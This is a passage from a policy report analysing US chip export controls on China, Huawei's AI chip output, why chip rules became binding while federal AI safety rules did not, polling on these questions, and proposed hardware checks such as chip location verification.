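The controls explain only part of the gap. American companies also have more money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. But lack of money cannot explain why companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips in six months, or why Chinese buyers turned to smugglers.

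ChinaTalk's sales figures also show that the controls began to have a large effect with the October 2023 rule. While the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them, equivalent to 155,000 H100s. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s, six times as many chips, but these were equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, less than one and a half times the earlier computing power.

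The controls slowed the growth of Chinese computing power but did not shrink it. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose share of world capacity halved over two years would still have more than five times as much computing power as before.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder. Huawei's projected 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is no more than 6 per cent.

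Epoch AI reached the 2026 figure by asking where Huawei could get enough memory:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese factories can make
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with newly smuggled memory

Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 restrictions took effect. Huawei had also evaded the controls to obtain about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 therefore overstates what China can make alone, and BIS was right to worry about stockpiling.

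Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. In late November, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Prices reflect the shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for its new Ascend 950DT card, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend. At the reported price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

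If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case in which China's capacity to make this memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that case, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably produce in 2028. The equipment controls contribute to the gap, because SMIC, Huawei's foundry, lacks the best lithography machines and so fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

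Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system. In September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But a faster design doesn't increase the supply of memory. Xu Zhijun, a senior Huawei executive, admitted that month that domestic demand far exceeded supply and that Huawei could send only a few test products abroad, according to 田 in *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*.

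Over the next few years, American licensing decisions could affect China's computing power more than Huawei's factories do. If most of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved for China were H200s, they would roughly match Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

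### Did the shortage slow Chinese models?

Chinese models remained behind the best American ones in 2026, but the size of the gap depends on the test. In the British and American hacking test in July, China's Kimi K3 completed about 60 per cent as many steps as the leading American models. On broader performance measures, Abiri puts the gap at 2 per cent by early 2025. These figures come from different years and measure different things, and a model that is slightly behind on short questions can be far behind on long tasks.

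Chinese companies can evidently train large models without Nvidia. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates the training with a standard approximation of six operations per active weight per token:

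6 × 48 billion weights × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

That is a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier safety law. Cunningham finds Meituan's account plausible, though outsiders cannot verify it, and places LongCat well below the leading models. He estimates that training the much stronger Kimi K3 took little more than twice as many operations, if it used a similar amount of text.

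The shortage slows such work. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model like K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing power, because developers first test many designs on smaller models. A company with few chips must test fewer ideas or wait longer for results.

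Chinese accounts of the chip shortage conflict. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei sells chips and has a commercial interest in that claim. Alibaba's top AI scientist thought the shortage would probably keep Chinese companies from taking the lead. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly treated four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia chip. Cunningham considers that ratio fair for running models, but thinks training takes eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip.

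Developers' choices are better evidence. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Critics of the controls answer that the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's cheap, strong models to better memory management and training on artificially generated data. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since efficient methods save money even when chips are plentiful. American companies can also use these methods once they are public, so a developer with ten times as many chips keeps that advantage even if a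 new method halves the computing power a model needs.

Publishing model weights also helps Chinese developers reach customers despite the shortage, because customers can run the models on their own chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This shows that people want cheap models they can run anywhere, but it is weak evidence of who has the most capable one.

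The controls probably slowed Chinese AI, mainly by limiting experiments and the number of users a company could serve, but the available evidence isn't enough to determine whether the delay was a few months or a year or more. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. American companies led before October 2022, so their lead today doesn't prove that the controls worked. A narrowing gap is also consistent with effective controls, since it might have closed completely without them. The Chinese government caused part of the 2026 shortage by discouraging purchases of the H200.

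### Time for safety work, or a faster race

The safety case for the controls depends on the size of the American lead. A developer whose competitor is a year behind has time to test a dangerous model for three months, but one whose competitor is a month behind may feel unable to wait that long. However, the chip rules do not require American developers to use the time for safety, and a company can just as easily use its lead to release more models.

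Controls might also make large training projects easier to monitor, because weaker chips need larger buildings and more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts to provide the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI worked this out partly from satellite images. The data centre has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

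But the controls give Chinese companies reasons to hide their computing power. ChinaTalk's estimates have the widest ranges for smuggled and rented chips, and it calls for cloud companies to identify their customers so that the government can at least count what they use. If Chinese developers switch to Huawei entirely, the United States will also lose the chance to attach licence conditions or tracking software to their chips.

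Opponents of the controls share Huang's view that they speed up Chinese chipmaking. As more developers use Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software that Huawei can fix. Huawei has also supported a start-up that built a prototype of an advanced Chinese lithography machine, though analysts think it will take years to match ASML's production machines. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway, and that the equipment controls keep Chinese companies from making them at scale.

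Beijing's resistance to the H200 supports the Institute for Progress's argument about demand, though earlier American cut-offs may have contributed to that resistance. The controls have probably increased Chinese investment in chips while limiting what it can achieve, and so far the limiting effect has been larger.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls pushed China to build cheap, open AI technology and give it away. If they are right, the controls have made AI riskier, since nobody can recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards. But Chinese companies also publish models to win customers, so the controls may be only part of the reason.

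They also doubt that China is racing as hard as Americans assume. Chinese developers must pass a security assessment before they release a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China has also discouraged its companies from buying better chips, which a country determined to win above all else would be unlikely to do. These are reasonable points against the China race argument, though a government can want both speed and control.

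### Retaliation over minerals

China can also withhold supplies, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. It first used that power, in a limited way, with its mineral bans of December 2024. In October 2025, shortly after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls. They covered some goods made outside China, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. The next month, the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

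China's limits on mineral exports had already helped persuade Washington to allow H20 sales again that July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia's sales had to resume so that China would restart shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis. Chinese retaliation thus harmed the United States and also led it to loosen its controls.

The exchange of chip controls and mineral restrictions is weaker evidence that the controls spoil cooperation on AI safety. The mineral restrictions were also part of a tariff dispute that would have continued without any chip rules, and the two governments did reach a bargain, though it was about trade. Still, the exchange makes Chinese officials more likely to suspect that an American proposal to limit AI for safety is another attempt to hold China back.

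### What would change minds

Supporters of the controls should lose confidence if Huawei's output rises well above 6 per cent of Nvidia's without foreign memory, or if a Chinese company matches the best American models using only domestic chips. Critics should reconsider if Chinese models fall further behind once the stockpiled memory is gone, or if Beijing keeps protecting Huawei even when American chips are freely available for a long period.

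None of this would settle the argument about safety. Better evidence would be an American developer delaying a risky model because it could do so without falling behind, or Chinese officials rejecting a safety agreement and citing the chip controls.

The controls were originally meant to keep advanced computing from China's military. Companies can obey a rule completely without serving its purpose, as Nvidia did when it sold China about 116,000 H800s. Later rules restricted China's computing power much better, but a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company serving millions of users, and the Horinger site alone may have more than enough. China's share of the world's AI compute could therefore keep falling without depriving its military of the chips it needs.

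## Why rivalry produced binding chip rules and not federal safety rules

The United States was competing with China over AI throughout 2022–2026, so rivalry alone cannot explain why chip controls became binding and federal safety rules did not. Five other explanations are plausible, and they overlap.

### A power that already existed

When officials decided to restrict chip exports in 2022, the Export Control Reform Act already let them issue a rule immediately and protected it from most lawsuits. No comparable statute covered the safety of AI models. Froman argues that without one, the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", such as using export law against Anthropic.

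The record of Congress supports this explanation, because proposals that needed a new law stalled whether they concerned chips or safety. By 4 December 2026, the GAIN AI Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the three chip bills meant for the defence bill had not become law, and neither had the FRONTIER Act. The federal rules that took effect all rested on older statutes. Still, the three chip bills came much closer to passing than any safety bill, so the lack of an existing statute for safety rules can't account for the whole difference.

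Officials also had some older powers they could use for safety. They relied on the Defense Production Act for the training-run reports and on emergency economic powers for the draft cloud rule, but neither led to a lasting rule.

A standing legal power also outlasts the rules officials make under it. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule, a worldwide chip rule, in May 2025, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this left the authority of the 2018 Act intact. The administration could therefore use the same Act against Anthropic in June 2026.

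### Who bears the cost

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. If a policy costs a few companies a great deal and benefits everyone else slightly, those companies have a strong reason to fight it, while few others have much reason to defend it. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a policy usually needs a crisis or a determined advocate to pass. In the opposite case, which he called client politics, a few people gain a lot and everyone else pays too little to notice.

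Nvidia, AMD and a few toolmakers bear most of the American cost of the chip controls, while any security benefit goes to the whole country. A frontier safety rule likewise puts the cost on a handful of developers and spreads the benefit widely. On Wilson's account, both should have been hard to adopt, so at first sight his account seems wrong about chips.

The chip rules were easier to adopt because much of their burden fell on Chinese buyers, who have no vote in the United States, and because BIS could act before the sellers had time to organize. Once the sellers had that time, Nvidia helped get the GAIN AI Act removed from the 2025 defence bill and obtained permission to sell first the H20 and then the H200, much as Wilson would have expected.

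The diffusion rule would have extended the costs of chip controls to American cloud companies and to buyers in most of the world, and the government abandoned it before anyone had to comply.

### Slowing a rival and slowing oneself

A country can increase its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers. A chip rule that delays the Chinese developers by four months increases the lead to twelve months, while a safety rule that delays the American developers by two months cuts it to six. Someone who cares only about the lead can consistently support the chip rule and oppose the safety rule.

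Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of people using rivalry with China to argue both for export controls and against regulating AI at home. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt also cited China as a reason not to regulate AI at home. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, David Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

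Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy. The article is therefore not a neutral source, though its scepticism about the race does not simply favour the funder's side.

A government can adopt a safety rule and still extend its lead if it also adopts a chip rule. In the example, adopting both would give it a lead of ten months, two more than it started with. The race argument therefore counts against a safety rule only if people want the largest possible lead, or if the safety rule would cause a delay longer than the time the chip rule adds to the lead. Officials also can't use the argument to decide which chips to sell, since people on both sides of the H200 dispute wanted the United States to stay ahead.

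### Measuring chips and measuring danger

A lawyer can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its datasheet in a minute, but nobody can measure a model's danger as easily. Testers have to guess what a criminal might ask the model, and they may miss an ability that someone discovers after release.

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by counting the computing power used in training. Caputo explains that this approach is attractive because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can see which companies are carrying them out. Researchers can also roughly predict a model's performance from how much data and computing power its developer uses.

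The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets out to regulate abilities. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators can establish through evaluations or by a decision of the European Commission. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. Caputo expects this presumption to matter more than the wording suggests, since it gives officials a definite cutoff.

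No American law bans the release of AI models above a set level of danger, because danger is hard to measure. But that difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of any federal safety law. Officials can easily check whether a company has published a safety plan or reported an incident, and California already requires both.

### Naming an enemy

National security claims can persuade people to accept measures they would otherwise resist. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, an idea that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader presents an issue as a threat to the country's survival, and if the audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures outside the normal rules of politics.

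BIS cited the urgency of the Chinese military threat as a reason to skip public comment on the October 2022 chip rule. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Appeals to competition with China did not always settle policy disputes. They did not save the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously. In the dispute over the diffusion rule, both sides were bipartisan and both claimed to be protecting the country's position. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House China committee, urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the rule. Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned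 against "draconian restrictions" that would help China.

Safety advocates can also make security claims. Biden's reporting requirement rested on a national defence law, and the FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties. The important difference may be that BIS could point to a threat from a foreign government, whereas a safety rule treats an American company's own product as the danger, and that company has lobbyists in Washington.

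### Seven cases

The table compares the explanations across seven cases. Its last column covers whether rivalry with China was necessary for each rule and whether it was sufficient to put a binding rule in place and keep it there.

| Case | Power already in law | Mainly few sellers or foreigners pay | Restrains China | Easy to measure | Security claim | Result by 4 December 2026 | Role of rivalry |
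|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding, later tightened | Necessary; sufficiency unclear |
| Training-run reports, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Binding, then revoked | Neither |
| Cloud identity checks, 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Never finished | Not sufficient |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Issued, never enforced | Necessary, not sufficient |
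| H200 sales, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licence still needed, but easier to get | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Binding for 18 days | Necessity unclear, not sufficient |
| State safety laws, from 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | Little | In force in California | Neither |

Without the rivalry, nobody would have restricted chip sales to China. The rivalry was probably unnecessary for the 2023 reports, which concerned what a model might do, whoever used it. California's legislators were worried about catastrophes, and China came up mainly as an argument against their legislation.

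The order against Anthropic is harder to classify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named Chinese intelligence in his letter, but Froman lists three rumoured causes: the reported bypass of the model's safeguards, Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, and a claim that the company had given a South Korean telecoms firm a powerful version without White House permission. None of these depends on rivalry with China. Rivalry alone was not enough to produce the order, since it had existed through all of Anthropic's earlier releases without leading to one.

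The cost explanation fits the federal cases best. The government kept licence requirements when most of the cost fell on a few chip sellers and Chinese buyers. It revoked, abandoned or failed to finish the three rules that placed broader duties on American developers, cloud companies or buyers in friendly countries. The explanation that people prefer to restrain a rival fits almost as well, and the cases can't really separate the two, because a rule that mainly restrains China will place much of its cost on Chinese buyers.

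The H200 sales are the hardest case for all five explanations. Every condition that favoured the October 2022 rule was still present in January 2026, yet the administration made the chips easier to buy. The president wanted revenue and trade deals, and his administration could easily loosen the controls using the same legal discretion that had made them easy to tighten.

The state laws pose a different difficulty because they passed when almost none of the conditions were present. Democrats controlled the legislature and governorship in both California and New York, and supporters did not face the 60-vote threshold that usually stops bills in the US Senate. One-party control may matter more than which party has it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that Texas and West Virginia, both Republican states, also passed AI laws that year, though not frontier safety laws.

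Seven cases are too few to establish which explanation is right. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover six at most. The cases also influenced one another, since the same agency wrote most of the rules and each new rule responded to problems with the last. The change of president makes the explanations even harder to separate. Biden's administration wrote all three of the rules that burdened Americans and allies most, so their failure might reflect Trump's hostility to Biden as much as that burden.

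Nobody can observe what the United States would have done without a serious competitor in AI. Even well-informed people found these outcomes hard to predict. In January 2025 Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS told Semafor that the new administration was unlikely to repeal the diffusion rule completely. The administration announced the repeal four months later.

### What the public wanted

Polls show that most Americans wanted both chip controls and safety rules, so public opinion does not seem to explain why the US adopted binding chip controls but not federal safety rules.

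On chips, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) found that 69 per cent of Americans would prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Support was highest among Republicans, at 87 per cent, but 61 per cent of Democrats agreed. The findings come from two surveys, in March and May, each of just over 1,000 adults.

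YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters in May for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a complete ban on AI chip sales to China. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent also wanted a complete ban, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 per cent would sell the best ones. Respondents read arguments for and against before answering, though the wording began with the statement that the United States was "far ahead" of China in AI chips. Opponents of sales most often chose the argument that AI is dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government, ahead of the argument that the United States is in a race.

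The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, asked 1,023 likely voters about the three chip bills on 18 June. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports 66 per cent support for the AI OVERWATCH Act, 63 per cent for the MATCH Act and 60 per cent for the Chip Security Act, with no more than 15 per cent opposed to any of them. Most voters had probably never heard of the bills, so their answers depend heavily on how the poll described them. In the same survey, the institute asked voters to choose between helping companies sell more technology and restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security", and 64 per cent chose restriction. The words "when needed" make that option hard to reject.

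Fewer people take a side when a poll lets them give a neutral answer. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of "foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". Forty per cent approved, 17 per cent disapproved and 44 per cent did neither. Support for chip controls is therefore broad but probably not strongly held.

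Support for caution at home is at least as broad. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which about 80 per cent preferred careful development to manage risks and 20 per cent preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 voters, in which 80 per cent prioritised protecting the public and 19 per cent prioritised innovation. The May question did not set safety against staying ahead of China, so the similar results suggest that mentioning China changes few minds, although the two questions also differed in other ways.

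These choices don't mention any downside to caution. A better question includes one, as the polling firm Change Research did when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI development.

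An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, of 1,040 Americans in June 2024, had found the same combination. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, and that 63 per cent of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to adversaries such as China.

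Most Americans care about the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent of 3,488 adults called it extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The two results are closer than the 72 and 43 per cent figures suggest, because a 6 out of 10 may mean "somewhat important".

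CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom wanted to slow AI down but also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

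There is little evidence that fear of China weakens support for regulation. America's New Majority Project claims that the threat of China leading in AI can weaken support for restrictions on American AI, but acknowledges that those who favored rapid development were still a minority.

A randomised experiment tests such claims better. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from a 2019 report. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning about war from Elon Musk or an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no article. Respondents then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China on the risks.

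The message about staying ahead had little effect. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people did not generally see competition and cooperation as opposites. But the experiment predates ChatGPT and did not cover safety rules for companies, so it is only indirect evidence about the later debate.

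Majorities in both parties supported restrictions on China, and more Republicans favoured AI regulation than opposed it, so public opinion cannot explain why only chip controls became binding federal rules. It may have made chip controls easier for Republicans to support, since their voters favoured them most strongly and were less keen on regulating AI at home. Democratic voters partly showed the reverse pattern.

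### Regulation sacrificed to the race

Abiri thinks the race argument is responsible for most of the damage to safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs any harm that oversight could prevent, and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that companies like it because it frees them from oversight and politicians like it because it is simple.

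He makes three claims against the argument. AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead disappears within months. Good regulation need not slow companies down, and may even help them by reducing uncertainty. Deregulation leaves the country more exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whichever side is ahead. He concludes that if every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, all of them become less safe.

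His account fits the revocation of Biden's reporting requirement and the campaign against state laws. It fits the chip rules less well, because there the same race led officials to regulate. His first claim also challenges the case for chip controls, since restricting chips to preserve a lead may achieve little if the lead lasts only months. A supporter could reply that methods spread quickly while chip factories take years to build, which is a good reason to treat the two differently.

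The least certain claim is that regulation causes little delay. Abiri relies partly on research that found strict environmental standards can encourage cleaner technology and usually do little harm to competitiveness. A rule that makes a company publish a safety plan would probably do just as little harm. But if a rule delays the release of a finished model by 90 days, the company loses 90 days of sales, however clear the rule is.

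Abiri argues that Beijing has also sacrificed regulation to compete, since in July 2023 it removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI in order to help Chinese companies. Yet it kept binding rules on its developers, including security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. Rivalry may therefore weaken such rules, but it does not have to prevent them, at least where the government wants them for its own reasons.

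### Regulation through components

Alanoca and Lévesque (2025), in *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, argue that the United States does regulate AI. They divide AI into layers, from chips and data centres at the bottom to chatbots at the top, and say that different governments regulate different layers. Early European rules concentrated on applications such as hiring and policing, to prevent discrimination and other social harms. The United States mostly left applications to the market but restricted chips and, under Biden, model weights.

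If they are right, the contrast between binding chip rules and missing safety rules depends partly on which layer of AI one examines. Washington was willing to regulate AI when it saw a military interest, and it chose the layer where it had the most control. This fits the explanations based on existing legal powers and security claims. Telling Nvidia which countries it may sell to is also a large interference in the AI industry, which counts against the claim that the American government opposes such interference in principle.

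Controls on components do not restrict what American companies build with them. Alanoca and Lévesque say it is hard to justify ignoring social harms while intervening so readily on chips.

"Iron grip" also overstates how firm the chip policy was. The article counts the Trump administration's chip deals with the United Arab Emirates as evidence of intervention. They are, but a government that negotiates exceptions one country at a time is exercising power without committing itself to a rule. By the time the article appeared in October 2025, the administration had abandoned the diffusion rule and allowed H20 sales again.

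## Which binding rules are politically reachable

In December 2026, the rules that required the least of American AI developers had the best prospects in Washington. The table lists six possible rules, starting with the one that would restrain those developers least directly.

| Rule | Who must comply | Authority | Who pays | What it does for safety | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
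| Location checks on exported chips | Chipmakers and exporters | Chip Security Act, or licence conditions under the 2018 Act | Chipmakers, then buyers | Exposes smuggling | Cleared for the defence bill, not passed |
| Customer checks by data centres | Chip sellers and data centres | 2018 Act abroad, emergency economic powers at home | The same companies | Shows who rents enough chips to train a large model | Partly binding abroad since November |
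| Security standards for model weights | Companies that want chips for data centres abroad | 2018 Act | Cloud companies and developers | Makes theft harder for anyone | Dropped with the diffusion rule |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Chipmakers and chip owners | 2018 Act for exports, new law at home | Chipmakers, then buyers | Could reveal or stop a very large training run | Technology unfinished |
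| Licences for model release | Developers with foreign users | 2018 Act, though lawyers dispute this | Developers and their customers | Can delay a dangerous release | Used once, for 18 days |
| Audits and incident reports | Frontier developers | New federal law | Developers | Tests safeguards and spreads lessons from accidents | Bills in Congress |

### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check has three steps:

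1. A trusted server at a known site sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number stops the owner from preparing an answer in advance. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance:

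maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and signals in optical fibre are slower. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shanghai and return.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that an owner could fool the location check with proxies or artificial delays. But these only slow replies, so they cannot make a chip in Shanghai seem close to Singapore. A more serious attack would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device in Singapore. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could sign replies, but it was designed for cloud security and offers little protection against someone who can take the chip apart.

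The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China, and signing the number would use part of that time.

A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it has been moved. CSIS points out that some data centres have no outside connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites whose chips did not reply. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

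The checks would be cheap. CSIS estimates that the software change would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest annual cost is about the price of 420 H100s at $30,000 each.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff privately told him about chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, so his account is second-hand.

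The Chip Security Act may not lead to signal timing. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require some way of detecting diverted chips. The department could choose "periodic" inspections over signal timing. Rehman objects that owners could hide the evidence before a scheduled visit, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise ones.

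### Customer checks and guarded weights

Data centres can identify their customers with methods that banks already use. Ansari rates these checks as achievable in the near term and cites President Biden's 2023 order as a precedent. The precedent is weak because the customer rule the order called for never took effect.

A customer can avoid attention by renting a few chips from each of several providers. Ansari describes one proposal in which each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. Providers would also have to share these totals, or the customer could stay below the threshold at each one.

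The November 2026 rule already requires chip sellers to find out whether foreign data centres serve Chinese companies. Extending the checks to foreign customers of American data centres looks politically reachable, since President Trump ordered a version of this in 2021. Checking American customers too would improve safety more, because most frontier models are American, but rivalry with China gives politicians little reason to require it.

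It offers a better reason to guard model weights against theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable foreign government.

Holland & Knight reports that the diffusion rule's security conditions for trusted data centres ended with the rest of the rule in November. BIS could still require similar standards as a condition of individual chip licences, and it already asks exporters of H200s to China to describe the buyer's physical security.

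Ball supports a domestic version of this exchange, in which the federal government would speed up permits for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity standards. He calls this "eminently achievable". Developers could avoid the standards by not seeking the faster permit, but few would want to wait longer for a data centre.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to working:

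| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Customer checks, location checks by software, a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proofs of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties approve it, connection limits built into chips |

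The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might tamper with them. A more secure design would give the chip an allowance that falls with each computation. Once the allowance ran out, the chip would stop working properly until it received a new signed licence.

In one version, 10,000 small security circuits would each control an essential part of the chip. At 40,000 transistors per circuit, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects that the circuits are too small to include proper protection against attacks.

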